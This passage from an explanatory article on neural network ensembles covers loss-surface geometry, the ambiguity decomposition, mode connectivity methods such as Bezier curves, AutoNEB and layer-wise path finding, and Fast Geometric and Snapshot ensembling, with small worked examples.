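# Loss-surface geometry, mode connectivity and the diversity of neural network ensembles

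## Ensembles, disagreement and the loss surface

An ensemble of neural networks is a group of networks trained for the same task whose predictions are averaged. The average is usually more accurate than a typical member because the members make different mistakes, which partly cancel. In the most common kind, the members share their design and training data and differ only in the random numbers used during training. It is not obvious why this is enough to make their mistakes differ, but the loss surface may help explain it. The loss surface is a network's error on its training data as a function of its trainable parameters.

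### Weights, training and the loss surface

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The results are the inputs to the next layer. The architecture sets the number of neurons and their connections, and the weights determine which function the network computes. Large networks have millions of weights or many more.

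Training a network means searching for weights that give a low training loss, a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples. The loss is squared error when the target is a number, and usually cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer) when the task is to name a class. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, takes a small batch of examples, finds the direction of weight change that lowers the loss on that batch fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats with the next batch. The weights start at random values (random initialisation), and the batches come in random order. The random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines both.

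Now treat all the weights of a network as the coordinates of one point. Each point has a training loss, and the loss surface is that loss over the whole space of points. A mode is a weight vector that training has brought to low loss. (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, use the word differently: for them a mode is a distinct function, so two weight vectors that compute the same function count once.)

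The loss surface of a model with two weights can be plotted in full. For an input $x = (x_1, x_2)$, the model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and it is trained on a single example, $x = (1,1)$ with target $y = 1$. The training loss is $(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$. This surface is a straight trough, with zero loss along the line $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. The weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both lie on this line, so every point on the straight path between them also has zero loss.

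The starting weights determine which of these points training reaches. The loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so each step of gradient descent changes both by the same amount and preserves their difference. A run that starts at $(0.5, -0.5)$ ends at $(1,0)$, while a run that starts at $(-0.5, 0.5)$ ends at $(0,1)$. The single training example determines only the sum of the final weights.

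### Averaging predictions and averaging weights

Ensembles of neural networks are older than deep learning. Hansen and Salamon proposed them in *Neural Network Ensembles* (1990) to reduce the error that remains after careful choice of architecture. A common way to make the members differ was to train them on different data. Bagging, the best-known version, trains each member on its own random resample of the training set, drawn with replacement.

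The deep ensemble method now in general use goes back to Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They wanted networks that give reliable probabilities, including on inputs unlike the training data. A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks of one architecture, each started from different random weights. In their method, each network is trained on the full training set, with its own random shuffling of the data. They recommended five networks as a default. Bagging, which trains each network on a random resample of the data, made results worse in their experiments. They attributed this to a resample containing only about 63% of the distinct training examples, since deep networks do better with more data.

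The drawback of an ensemble is that five networks need five forward passes (runs of a network on an input) for every prediction. Weight averaging takes less computation because it averages the networks' weights into a single network, which needs one forward pass. For the two-weight model, both methods give the same prediction. The average of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the output of the averaged model on any input equals the average of the two original models' outputs. This holds for every model whose output is linear in its weights.

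In a network with two or more layers, averaging weights is not equivalent to averaging predictions, because weights in successive layers multiply. *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe, 2014) studies the smallest such model, which predicts $w_1w_2x$ and has to output 1 at $x = 1$. The weights $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2)$ both do this perfectly, and so does the average of their predictions. The average of their weights is $(1.25, 1.25)$, which outputs 1.5625 instead of 1.

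### The puzzle

Networks that differ only in their random seed make different errors, even though they have the same architecture and training data and reach similar accuracy. If training always arrived at the same function, wherever it started, an ensemble of these networks would do no better than a single one.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offered a partial answer. They argued that bagging is useful for methods that always return the same solution from the same data. Neural networks typically have many local optima, low points on the loss surface from which every small step leads upward, so training from a different starting point can lead to a different solution even on the same data. Fort and colleagues turned this into the testable hypothesis that members of a deep ensemble come from different modes, by which they mean different functions, while methods that save compute by varying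 the weights around one trained network stay within a single mode. Their measurements, covered in a later section, support this hypothesis.

They measured disagreement, the share of test inputs on which two networks predict different classes. Disagreement is one measure of functional diversity, which is how much networks differ in their predictions rather than in their weights. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the weight vector but not the function. Because of this permutation symmetry, two networks can be far apart on the loss surface and still make identical predictions.

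### Why disagreement lowers the error

For squared error, an exact identity links the error of an ensemble to the differences among its members. It comes from Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. Take one input with true value $y$, let $f_1, \dots, f_M$ be the predictions of the $M$ members, and let $\bar f$ be their mean, which is the ensemble's prediction. Split each member's error in two:

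$$f_i - y = (f_i - \bar f) + (\bar f - y).$$

Square both sides and average over the members:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2 + (\bar f - y)^2 + 2(\bar f - y)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f).$$

The last term is zero, because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. Rearranging gives

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2.$$

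The ensemble's error equals the mean error of its members minus the spread of their predictions around the mean prediction. Krogh and Vedelsby call this spread the ambiguity.

The two-weight model gives an example. At the new input $x = (1,0)$, the solution $(1,0)$ predicts 1 and the solution $(0,1)$ predicts 0. If the true value is 0.4, their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.26. The ensemble predicts 0.5, and each member is 0.5 away from that, so the spread is 0.25. The ensemble's error is therefore $0.26 - 0.25 = 0.01$, matching the direct calculation $(0.5 - 0.4)^2$.

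The identity holds on every input, so the ensemble can never do worse than its average member, though it can do worse than its best one. If the truth at $(1,0)$ were 0 instead of 0.4, the solution $(0,1)$ would be exactly right and the ensemble would have an error of 0.25. The spread doesn't depend on the truth, so it can be measured on unlabelled inputs. Identical networks have no spread, and Krogh and Vedelsby remark that a million copies of one network hold no more information than the one. The algebra isn't specific to neural networks, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the same formula to panels of AI forecasters.

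For classification with cross-entropy loss, the same identity holds if the ensemble averages its members' logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities. The spread term is then the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the ensemble's prediction and each member's. Deep ensembles average the probabilities instead. Their cross-entropy still cannot exceed the members' mean, but Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that the size of the gain depends on the true labels, as it also does when the loss is the number of wrong answers.

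More spread lowers an ensemble's error only if the members' mean error rises by less than the spread does. In the two-weight model, the weights $(3,-2)$ and $(-2,3)$ also fit the training example exactly, and at $x = (1,0)$ they predict 3 and −2. The spread is now 6.25, twenty-five times what it was, but the mean member error has risen to 6.26, so the ensemble's error is still 0.01. Wood and colleagues saw the same trade-off in practice when they built ensembles to recognise handwritten digits, some from small networks with 20 hidden neurons each and others from larger networks with 100. The small networks were considerably more diverse, but the ensemble of large ones was better because its members were much stronger.

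### Connected solutions that still differ

The simplest way to examine how two modes are connected on the loss surface is to measure the loss at evenly spaced points on the straight line between their weight vectors. The loss barrier is the highest loss on that line minus the mean loss of its two ends. When the barrier is close to zero, the modes have linear mode connectivity, and a region of low loss whose modes all connect linearly to one another is a basin. Mode connectivity is a weaker property, which requires only that some continuous path of low loss, usually a curved one, joins the two modes.

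Weight averaging depends directly on the loss barrier between two networks, because the average of their weight vectors is the midpoint of the line between them, and the loss at that point is the loss of the averaged network. Researchers often control how close two networks end up by training one network for a while, copying it, and then training the copies on the data in different orders. The moment when the orders diverge is called the split point.

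In the two-weight model, the barrier between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is exactly zero, and the whole floor of the trough is one basin. The surface is convex, which Yunis (2026) defines in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* to mean that the loss on a straight line between any two points never rises above the straight-line interpolation of the losses at its ends. Yet the two solutions give different answers at $x = (1,0)$, and averaging them removes nearly all of the error. They differ because the training example does not constrain the difference between the two weights, and the output at the new input depends on that difference. So two modes joined by a low-loss path can still be different functions, and an ensemble can be diverse without a barrier between its members.

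### The belief that modes are isolated

The older picture of neural networks had no such connections. Training from two seeds led to two separate minima, each surrounded by high loss. This seemed to give an easy answer to the puzzle about ensembles, since different minima would naturally correspond to different functions.

Auer, Herbster and Warmuth showed in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (1995) that the number of local minima can grow exponentially with the dimension, even for one neuron. Permutation symmetry creates more minima in networks with hidden layers. Ten hidden neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so a mode of a network with a hidden layer of that size generally has millions of equivalent copies elsewhere on the surface.

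Goodfellow and colleagues measured the loss along the straight line from a network's random starting weights to its trained weights and found a smooth descent with almost no obstacles. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) later found that on larger modern tasks the loss along that line stays high until close to the end. Between two networks trained from different seeds, however, Goodfellow and colleagues found a barrier of higher loss. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) measured the test error along such lines for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Halfway between two separately trained VGG-16 networks, the error reached 90%, the same as random guessing. For two newer architectures, ResNet-158 and Wide ResNet-28-10,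 the worst error on the line was 80% and 66%. A slice of the loss surface through three separately trained networks showed three separate pits.

High loss along the straight line between two solutions does not prove that a barrier separates them. In Goodfellow and colleagues' two-layer model, the weights $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2)$ both have zero loss, while the midpoint between them has a loss of about 0.32. But every pair of positive weights with $w_1w_2 = 1$ also has zero loss, and these pairs form a curve joining the two solutions. Evidence of similar curves in large networks came only in 2018, when Garipov and colleagues and, independently, Draxler and colleagues, in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found low-loss paths between networks from separate runs.

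## Finding low-loss paths between separately trained networks

The straight line between two separately trained networks is easy to test but usually passes through a region of high loss. To find a lower-loss path, Garipov and colleagues connected two trained networks with a flexible curve and trained the curve while keeping its endpoints fixed.

### Training a curve with one bend

Let $\hat w_1$ and $\hat w_2$ be the weight vectors of two networks trained from different random initial weights. A curve $\phi_\theta(t)$ gives a weight vector for every $t$ between 0 and 1, with $\phi_\theta(0) = \hat w_1$ and $\phi_\theta(1) = \hat w_2$. Its bend, $\theta$, is a third weight vector of the same size, and it is the only thing that training changes. The simpler of the two shapes that Garipov and colleagues tried is a polygonal chain, two straight segments that meet at $\theta$:

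$$\phi_\theta(t) = \begin{cases} 2\big(t\theta + (0.5 - t)\hat w_1\big), & 0 \le t \le 0.5 \\ 2\big((t - 0.5)\hat w_2 + (1 - t)\theta\big), & 0.5 \le t \le 1. \end{cases}$$

The other is a quadratic Bezier curve, which is smooth. It bends towards $\theta$ but generally doesn't pass through it:

$$\phi_\theta(t) = t^2\,\hat w_2 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + (1-t)^2\,\hat w_1.$$

The training procedure is short:

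1. Place $\theta$ at the midpoint of the straight line between the two networks.
2. Draw a value of $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the weights $\phi_\theta(t)$, run a batch of training examples through the network with those weights, and find the gradient of the loss.
4. Multiply that gradient by the coefficient of $\theta$ at this $t$ (for the Bezier curve, $2t(1-t)$) and move $\theta$ a small step in the opposite direction.
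5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops falling.

The search can be worked by hand in Goodfellow and colleagues' two-layer model, which predicts $w_1w_2x$ and has to output 1 at $x = 1$. If $\theta$ starts at $(1.25, 1.25)$, the midpoint of the solutions $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2)$, the Bezier curve is the straight line between them. If the first draw is $t = 0.5$, the gradient is evaluated at $(1.25, 1.25)$, where it is about 1.41 for each weight. The coefficient of $\theta$ is 0.5, so a step size of 0.1 lowers both coordinates of $\theta$ by 0.07, to 1.18. Later steps continue in the same direction. Once $\theta$ reaches $(0.75, 0.75)$, the curve passes through $(1, 1)$, where the loss is zero, and the loss anywhere on the curve is at most 0.00025, compared with a maximum of 0.32 on the straight line.

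Step 2 involves a compromise. The natural quantity to minimise is the average loss over the length of the curve,

$$\hat\ell(\theta) = \frac{\int_0^1 v(t)\,L(\phi_\theta(t))\,dt}{\int_0^1 v(t)\,dt},$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $v(t)$ is the speed at which the curve moves through weight space at $t$. This average gives each stretch of the curve a weight proportional to its length. But moving $\theta$ changes those lengths, so the gradient has to account for the changing weights as well as the changing loss, and for Bezier curves this is intractable. Garipov and colleagues therefore minimised

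$$\ell(\theta) = \int_0^1 L(\phi_\theta(t))\,dt,$$

which treats all values of $t$ equally. The distribution of $t$ no longer depends on $\theta$, so the gradient at one random $t$ is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the whole integral. The drawback is that stretches where the curve moves quickly get too little weight. For a chain with two segments of equal length the two averages are identical, and on all the curves that Garipov and colleagues trained they were very close. An average can still hide a narrow spike, so they also recorded the worst value among 121 evenly spaced points on each curve.

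Networks with batch normalisation need one more step before testing. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's output using its mean and standard deviation, which come from the current batch during training and from running averages collected during training at test time. A network at some point on the curve has no such averages, because training visited its exact weights at most once, so Garipov and colleagues made an extra pass over the data to compute them for each point they tested. When training the curve, an epoch (one pass through the training data) usually took less than 50% longer than an epoch of ordinary training.

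### Straight lines and curves compared

The table gives the highest test error, in percent, that Garipov and colleagues measured on each kind of path. The endpoint column gives the error of the worse of the two trained networks. CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10, with 100 classes.

| Network and data | Endpoints | Straight line | Bezier curve | Chain with one bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0 | 90.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
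| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 4.6 | 66.6 | 4.8 | 10.4 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9 | 99.0 | 31.2 | 30.9 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4 | 98.8 | 26.1 | 26.1 |

Error along the Bezier curves stays within two percentage points of the endpoints' error in every case. The chains are nearly as good, except for the Wide ResNet, where error on the chain peaks at more than twice that of the endpoints. Training loss follows the same pattern. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it reaches 2.57 on the straight line, slightly worse than random guessing, but never exceeds the endpoints' 0.04 on the Bezier curve.

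A recurrent network that predicts the next word gave a similar result. The two endpoints had a test perplexity of about 79, where perplexity is lower when the network gives the correct word a higher probability. Perplexity peaked at 616 along the straight line between them and at 84 along the Bezier curve.

The curves are longer than the straight lines between the same endpoints, but not by a large factor. For the three CIFAR-10 networks in the table, the Bezier curve was 1.55 to 2.13 times as long.

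There is more than one such curve between two networks. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Garipov and colleagues trained two chains with the same endpoints but different random seeds. The bends ended up 29.6 apart, while the endpoints were 50 apart. Both bends started from the same midpoint, so this distance probably understates how far apart they could be. The result suggests that low loss extends over a broad region, and that training a curve finds one path through it.

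Larger networks were easier to connect. Garipov and colleagues took a network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers and varied the size of the fully connected layers. As these layers grew, the highest loss on the curve moved closer to the loss at its endpoints, and the curve became shorter relative to the straight line between them.

### AutoNEB

Draxler and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different method in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*. They looked for the path whose highest loss is as low as possible, rather than minimising the average loss on a curve. To find it, they adopted the nudged elastic band, a method chemists use to study how a molecule gets from one stable arrangement to another.

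The method places a chain of intermediate weight vectors, called pivots, on the straight line between the two networks, and moves each pivot downhill on the loss surface. If a pivot simply followed the gradient, it would slide along the chain into one of the two endpoints, and the high ground in between would have no pivots left on it. So the method removes the part of the gradient that points along the path. A pivot $p_i$ moves in the direction

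$$F_i = (g_i \cdot \hat\tau_i)\,\hat\tau_i - g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss at that pivot and $\hat\tau_i$ is a vector of length one that points along the path there. In the original method, springs between neighbouring pivots keep them evenly spaced. Draxler and colleagues found no spring stiffness that worked for all their networks, so they re-spaced the pivots after every step instead.

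The automated version, AutoNEB, also sets the number of pivots. After each round of optimisation it measures the loss at nine points between each pair of neighbours. It adds a pivot wherever the loss rises above the straight-line estimate by at least 20% of the range of loss along the path. A full run had 14 rounds of 1,000 or 2,000 steps each and took about as much computation as training the network once.

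AutoNEB can find a poor path. Draxler and colleagues addressed this by using several networks at once. A low-loss path from A to B and another from B to C together form a path from A to C, whose highest loss is the higher of the two paths' maximum losses. They first connected one network to all the others, then repeatedly removed the worst connection and looked for a better one between a different pair.

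They did this with ten trained networks for each architecture. The networks made different mistakes, and for the modern architectures, any two shared at most 70% of their misclassified test images. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the training loss averaged 0.016 at the modes and 0.032 at the highest point of the paths, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network, and test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%. For the best network, a DenseNet with 100 layers, test error rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. The increases in loss and error were larger for small networks and harder data. On CIFAR-10, the test error of the smallest convolutional network, with one layer of 12 channels, rose from 21.4% to 23.6%. On CIFAR-100, the training loss of ResNet-56 rose about sevenfold, from 0.043 to 0.298, which is still well below the 4.6 of an untrained network.

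### Paths that reveal nothing

Some paths exist for reasons unrelated to what training found. Garipov and colleagues give an example for networks without batch normalisation that use the ReLU function, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If layer $i$ of a trained $n$-layer network has weights $W_i$ and constant terms (biases) $b_i$, then replacing these with $tW_i$ and $t^i b_i$ in every layer, for a factor $t$ between 0 and 1, shrinks the network.

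Suppose the weights of every layer in a ReLU network are multiplied by $t > 0$, and the bias of layer $k$ by $t^k$. The first layer's output is then scaled by $t$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(tz) = t\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, the second layer's inputs are also scaled by $t$, and its output is scaled by $t^2$. After $n$ layers the logits are $t^n$ times the original ones, so the predicted class doesn't change. Any two networks can therefore be joined by shrinking one to zero and growing the other from zero, and except at zero itself the accuracy never falls below that of the worse network.

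The loss does change along this path. In a network with 16 layers, halving the weights divides the logits by 65,536, so every class gets almost the same probability. On CIFAR-10 the loss is then about 2.3, the same as for an untrained network. High accuracy along a path is therefore not enough to show connectivity unless the loss also stays low.

A low-loss path can join networks that compute the same function. In the two-layer model, the zero-loss curve joins two sets of weights that both compute $f(x) = x$. ReLU networks also have such curves, because multiplying the weights into a neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the output unchanged. An ensemble of points on such a curve would be no better than one network. The curves that Garipov and colleagues trained do contain networks with different predictions, since averaging the predictions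 of an endpoint and a point partway along the curve lowered the error.

### Why spare neurons connect solutions

Draxler and colleagues use a small example to show how extra neurons open a path between solutions. The exclusive-or problem asks for an output of 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and a network can solve it with two hidden neurons. Swapping the neurons gives another solution. With only these two neurons, every continuous path between the solutions passes through weights that get at least one input wrong.

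A third neuron, Charlie, removes the obstacle. Charlie first copies Bob's incoming weights, and the output layer switches from Bob to Charlie. Bob now has no effect on the output, so his incoming weights can change to Alice's without raising the loss. The output layer then switches from Alice to Bob, and Alice replaces Charlie in the same way, which leaves Charlie idle again. The network's output stays correct for every input throughout.

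Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, proved a general result about such paths before the experiments of 2018. They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer. With two hidden neurons, they found two solutions with almost no loss where every path between them reaches a loss of at least one half. This barrier shrinks as neurons are added. If two networks both have a loss of at most $\lambda$, a path joins them on which the loss never exceeds the larger of $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is of order $m^{-1/n}$ for $m$ hidden neurons and $n$ inputs. The guarantee is weak for images, because halving $\epsilon$ takes about $2^n$ times as many neurons and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs.

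Freeman and Bruna also had an algorithm for finding paths between two trained networks. It starts from the midpoint of the straight line between them and trains that network until its loss is low enough. It then does the same on the lines from the new network to each of the original two, and continues until the loss is low along every short segment. The algorithm connected networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and next-word prediction, but the CIFAR-10 networks had a test accuracy of only about 80%.

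Several later proofs covered networks with more neurons than training examples, which is also unrealistic for most networks. Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, relied instead on a property of the trained network. Roughly, they call a solution $\epsilon$-dropout stable if one can switch off some half of the neurons in each hidden layer and rescale the outputs of the rest without raising the loss by more than $\epsilon$. They proved that a path joins any two such solutions, and that the loss along it is at most $\epsilon$ above the loss of the worse solution.

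The construction is easiest to see with one hidden layer. The network's output is linear in the weights of its last layer, and the loss is convex in the output. On a straight line that changes only the last layer, the loss therefore never rises above its value at the higher end. To get from network A to network B:

1. Change A's last layer in a straight line until it uses only half of A's neurons. Dropout stability keeps the loss low.
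2. The idle neurons no longer affect the output, so give them the incoming weights of the half of B's neurons that B can manage with.
3. Change the last layer in a straight line from A's neurons to B's.
4. A's neurons are now idle. Use them to restore the rest of B, moving neurons into their proper positions where necessary.

Halfway through step 3, the network's output is the mean of the outputs of two half-sized networks, one from A and one from B. The path therefore passes through a small ensemble inside a single network, and the two functions it joins can be quite different.

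Ordinary training seems to produce dropout stability at least some of the time. Kuditipudi and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits without dropout (a training method that randomly switches off neurons) and found them fairly dropout stable. They also constructed a path between two VGG-11 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The training loss stayed fairly low along this path but reached 2.34 on the straight line between the networks. This was an easier test because both networks had been trained with dropout. *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) extends the link between dropout stability and connectivity to the solutions that stochastic gradient descent finds in very wide networks.

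Making a network wider does not guarantee that all its minima are connected. Kuditipudi and colleagues proved that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer of any width, there is a dataset, generated by a network with only two hidden neurons, on which some perfect solutions have no zero-loss path between them. The connectivity found in the 2018 experiments therefore applies to the solutions that training reaches on realistic data, not to every minimum of every loss surface.

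### A challenge to the first experiments

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, questioned how reliable both of the 2018 methods are. The training script that Garipov and colleagues released uses random seed 1 by default, so anyone who runs it twice without changing the seed gets two endpoint networks that started from the same initial weights. Tian and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks this way and found that the cosine similarity between their weights (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.45 and 0.98, depending on the layer. When they used different seeds, the similarity was close to zero, and the curve they trained between the two networks had a training loss above 1.15 at its worst point.

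They conclude that the published results came from nearby modes, but the evidence is incomplete because the 2018 curve experiments ran in TensorFlow and the script with the default seed is written for PyTorch. The failure on a properly independent pair of networks is a more serious problem for the one-bend method, though it is only one pair.

Tian and colleagues also ran AutoNEB four times on ResNet-20 with its original settings. The highest training losses on the paths were 0.52, 0.54, 1.54 and 1.65, whereas Draxler and colleagues had reported an average of 0.032. Part of the gap could arise because Draxler and colleagues replaced bad paths, a step that a single run leaves out. But the loss in every run was at least sixteen times the published average, so replacing an occasional bad path seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

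Their own algorithm, Low-Loss Path Finding, starts at one trained network and moves towards the other in thousands of small steps. Each step has four parts:

1. Move the weights of some of the layers slightly towards the destination.
2. Rescale those weights to restore their original variance. Mixing two unrelated sets of weights makes them smaller on average, and this interferes with further training.
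3. Train briefly on ordinary batches until the loss is below a threshold.
4. Rescale again and record the result as the next point on the path.

The choice of which layers to move matters most. Moving all layers together works for a small network on handwritten digits but fails for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Tian and colleagues instead add the layers in stages, usually in the order data pass through the network.

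With this algorithm they connected at least ten pairs of independently trained networks for each of three architectures, including a small vision transformer, and the training loss stayed below 0.1 along every path. With more computation and tuning, they kept it below 0.006 for ResNet-18. They also connected newer architectures such as MobileNet and EfficientNet, and pairs of networks trained with different settings. To check for barriers between recorded points, they measured the loss along the short lines between neighbouring points and found it low there too.

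These paths are much more complex than a curve with one bend, and finding them takes a lot of computation. Connecting two ResNet-18 networks took the equivalent of at least 3,584 epochs, compared with 30 to train each network. Test loss also rose along the ResNet-18 path, although training loss did not. The newer evidence that independently trained networks are connected is therefore stronger than the evidence that the connections are simple.

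### Generative models and other optimisers

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) adapted the layer-by-layer algorithm to a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and to NanoCLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The diffusion model was trained on pictures of flowers. They changed the order in which the algorithm moves layers to suit each architecture. For the diffusion model, they moved matching layers from its two halves at neighbouring stages. They also replaced plain gradient descent in the training step with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

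On the diffusion model, the highest training loss was 0.03 on the path found by Yao and colleagues and 0.17 on one from AutoNEB. On NanoCLIP, the highest losses were 0.09 and 6.69, and accuracy on the AutoNEB path fell to 5%. Yao and colleagues connected one pair of networks for each model, so it is hard to know how typical these results are.

Yao and colleagues took 41 networks along the diffusion model's path, generated 1,000 images with each, and scored the images by how closely their statistics matched those of real images. The networks in the middle generally scored worse than the endpoints, although their training loss was about the same.

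Similar methods have worked on more specialised problems. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) applies Tian and colleagues' algorithm to networks trained on addition modulo 97, with a loss threshold of 0.001. *Essentially No Energy Barrier Between Independent Fermionic Neural Quantum State Minima* (2026) adapts AutoNEB to networks that represent the quantum states of particles such as electrons, and whose loss is the physical energy of the system.

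The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also determine which solutions connect. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts whole weight matrices at a time. In theory, AdamW favours solutions in which no single weight is large, while Muon favours solutions in which no weight matrix can stretch its input much.

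Zhang and colleagues built a small example in which no low-loss path connects the solutions favoured by AdamW and Muon. The network has two hidden ReLU neurons, and the training inputs come in opposite pairs, $x$ and $-x$, with nonzero targets. A ReLU neuron without a bias responds to at most one input of each pair, so the two neurons have to divide every pair between them. To switch from one input of a pair to the other, a neuron must pass through a point where it responds to neither. The other neuron responds to at most one of them, so the network outputs zero for an input with a nonzero target. Each way of dividing the pairs therefore gives a separate region of zero loss. Zhang and colleagues chose the data so that the two optimizers favour different regions, and any path between these regions reaches a loss of at least one half.

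This barrier depends on the network being small. In a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer, all zero-loss solutions are connected, whichever optimiser found them. Zhang and colleagues proved the stronger result that solutions satisfying the same optimiser's constraint are connected by a path on which every point also satisfies it.

They also tested pairs of GPT-2-type language models with about 30 million weights, lining up each pair's internal components and then training a chain with one bend between the models. The bend reduced the barrier in validation loss from 0.34 to 0.05 for pairs trained with AdamW on a collection of books, and from 0.32 to 0.04 for pairs trained with Muon. In a slightly larger version of the network, a path from an AdamW model to a Muon model began at a loss of 3.51 and ended at 3.48, and no measured point between them exceeded 3.55.

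## Building an ensemble from points near one trained network

Predictions change along a low-loss curve that joins two trained networks, even though the loss barely does. Garipov and colleagues tested how far along the curve one has to move from an endpoint to find a network that is useful in an ensemble with it. They took a curve between two ResNet-164 networks trained separately on CIFAR-100 and ensembled the endpoint at $t = 0$ with the network at position $t$, for different values of $t$. The pair's test error starts to fall at about $t = 0.1$, and from $t = 0.4$ onwards it is as low as the error of an ensemble of the two endpoints.

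On a chain with one bend, the bend is at $t = 0.5$, so $t = 0.1$ is a fifth of the way from the endpoint to the bend and $t = 0.4$ is four fifths of the way. A network can therefore be as good an ensemble partner as a separately trained one without being near the other end of the curve. But finding the curve required a second trained network. The test shows that useful variety exists close to a mode in at least one direction, which doesn't guarantee that a method starting from a single network will find it.

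### Fifty networks from one curve

Garipov and colleagues also built a larger ensemble from a chain with one bend, again between two ResNet-164 networks on CIFAR-100. They averaged the predictions of 50 networks evenly spaced along the chain. The test error was 21.03%, compared with 22.0% for an ensemble of the two endpoints and 21.01% for an ensemble of three independently trained networks. Three networks are the natural comparison because the two endpoints and the bend define the whole chain.

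The networks between these three points are overconfident. Their error is about the same as at the endpoints and the bend, but their loss is higher on both training and test images. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes more heavily, so the loss can rise while the number of mistakes stays the same.

Overconfidence also hurts an ensemble's accuracy. Suppose one network gives 90% probability to the wrong one of two classes, and another gives 80% to the right one. Their average gives 55% to the wrong class. Halving the first network's logits lowers its 90% to 75%, and the average then gives 52.5% to the right class, even though the first network still predicts the wrong one.

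This correction is a form of temperature scaling, which divides a network's logits by a constant. Garipov and colleagues rescaled the logits of each network on the chain by a factor inversely proportional to its loss, and the ensemble's error fell from 21.03% to 20.7%.

The method requires too much computation to be practical. It needs two trained endpoints and a trained curve, and every prediction takes 50 forward passes. Each of the 50 networks also needs its own batch normalisation pass over the training data.

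### Fast Geometric Ensembling

Garipov and colleagues designed a cheaper method around the same idea. If many low-loss paths pass through a mode, then training can move away from it along one of them without knowing where the path leads. Their method, Fast Geometric Ensembling (FGE), controls this movement through the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step:

1. Train one network in the usual way for about 80% of the training budget.
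2. Continue training with a learning rate that falls in a straight line from a high value to a low one and then rises again. Each cycle lasts 2 to 4 epochs.
3. Save a copy of the weights whenever the learning rate reaches its lowest value.
4. Repeat the cycle until the budget runs out.
5. At test time, run all the saved copies and average their predictions.

While the learning rate is high, the weights move quickly and the test error rises. As the learning rate falls, the network settles and the error comes back down. Garipov and colleagues trained a ResNet-164 normally for 125 epochs, then for 22 more in 4-epoch cycles, with the learning rate varying between 0.05 and 0.0005. They saved a copy of the network in the middle of each cycle, when the learning rate was lowest. These copies, saved after 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22 epochs, gave them six networks in the training time of one. For VGG-16,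 they used 2-epoch cycles and ran the procedure twice, starting from the weights at epochs 120 and 156, which produced 22 networks in a total of 200 epochs.

The loss measured on the straight lines between consecutive copies remained low throughout, which indicates that FGE stays in a region of low loss. The loss was even lower between the copies than at the copies themselves. This observation is closely tied to stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights of such copies instead of their predictions.

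### Short steps and long steps

FGE was a response to an earlier method that also saves several networks from one training run. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, divided the whole of training into cycles. In each cycle the learning rate starts high and falls to almost zero along a cosine curve:

$$\alpha(u) = \frac{\alpha_0}{2}\big(\cos(\pi u) + 1\big),$$

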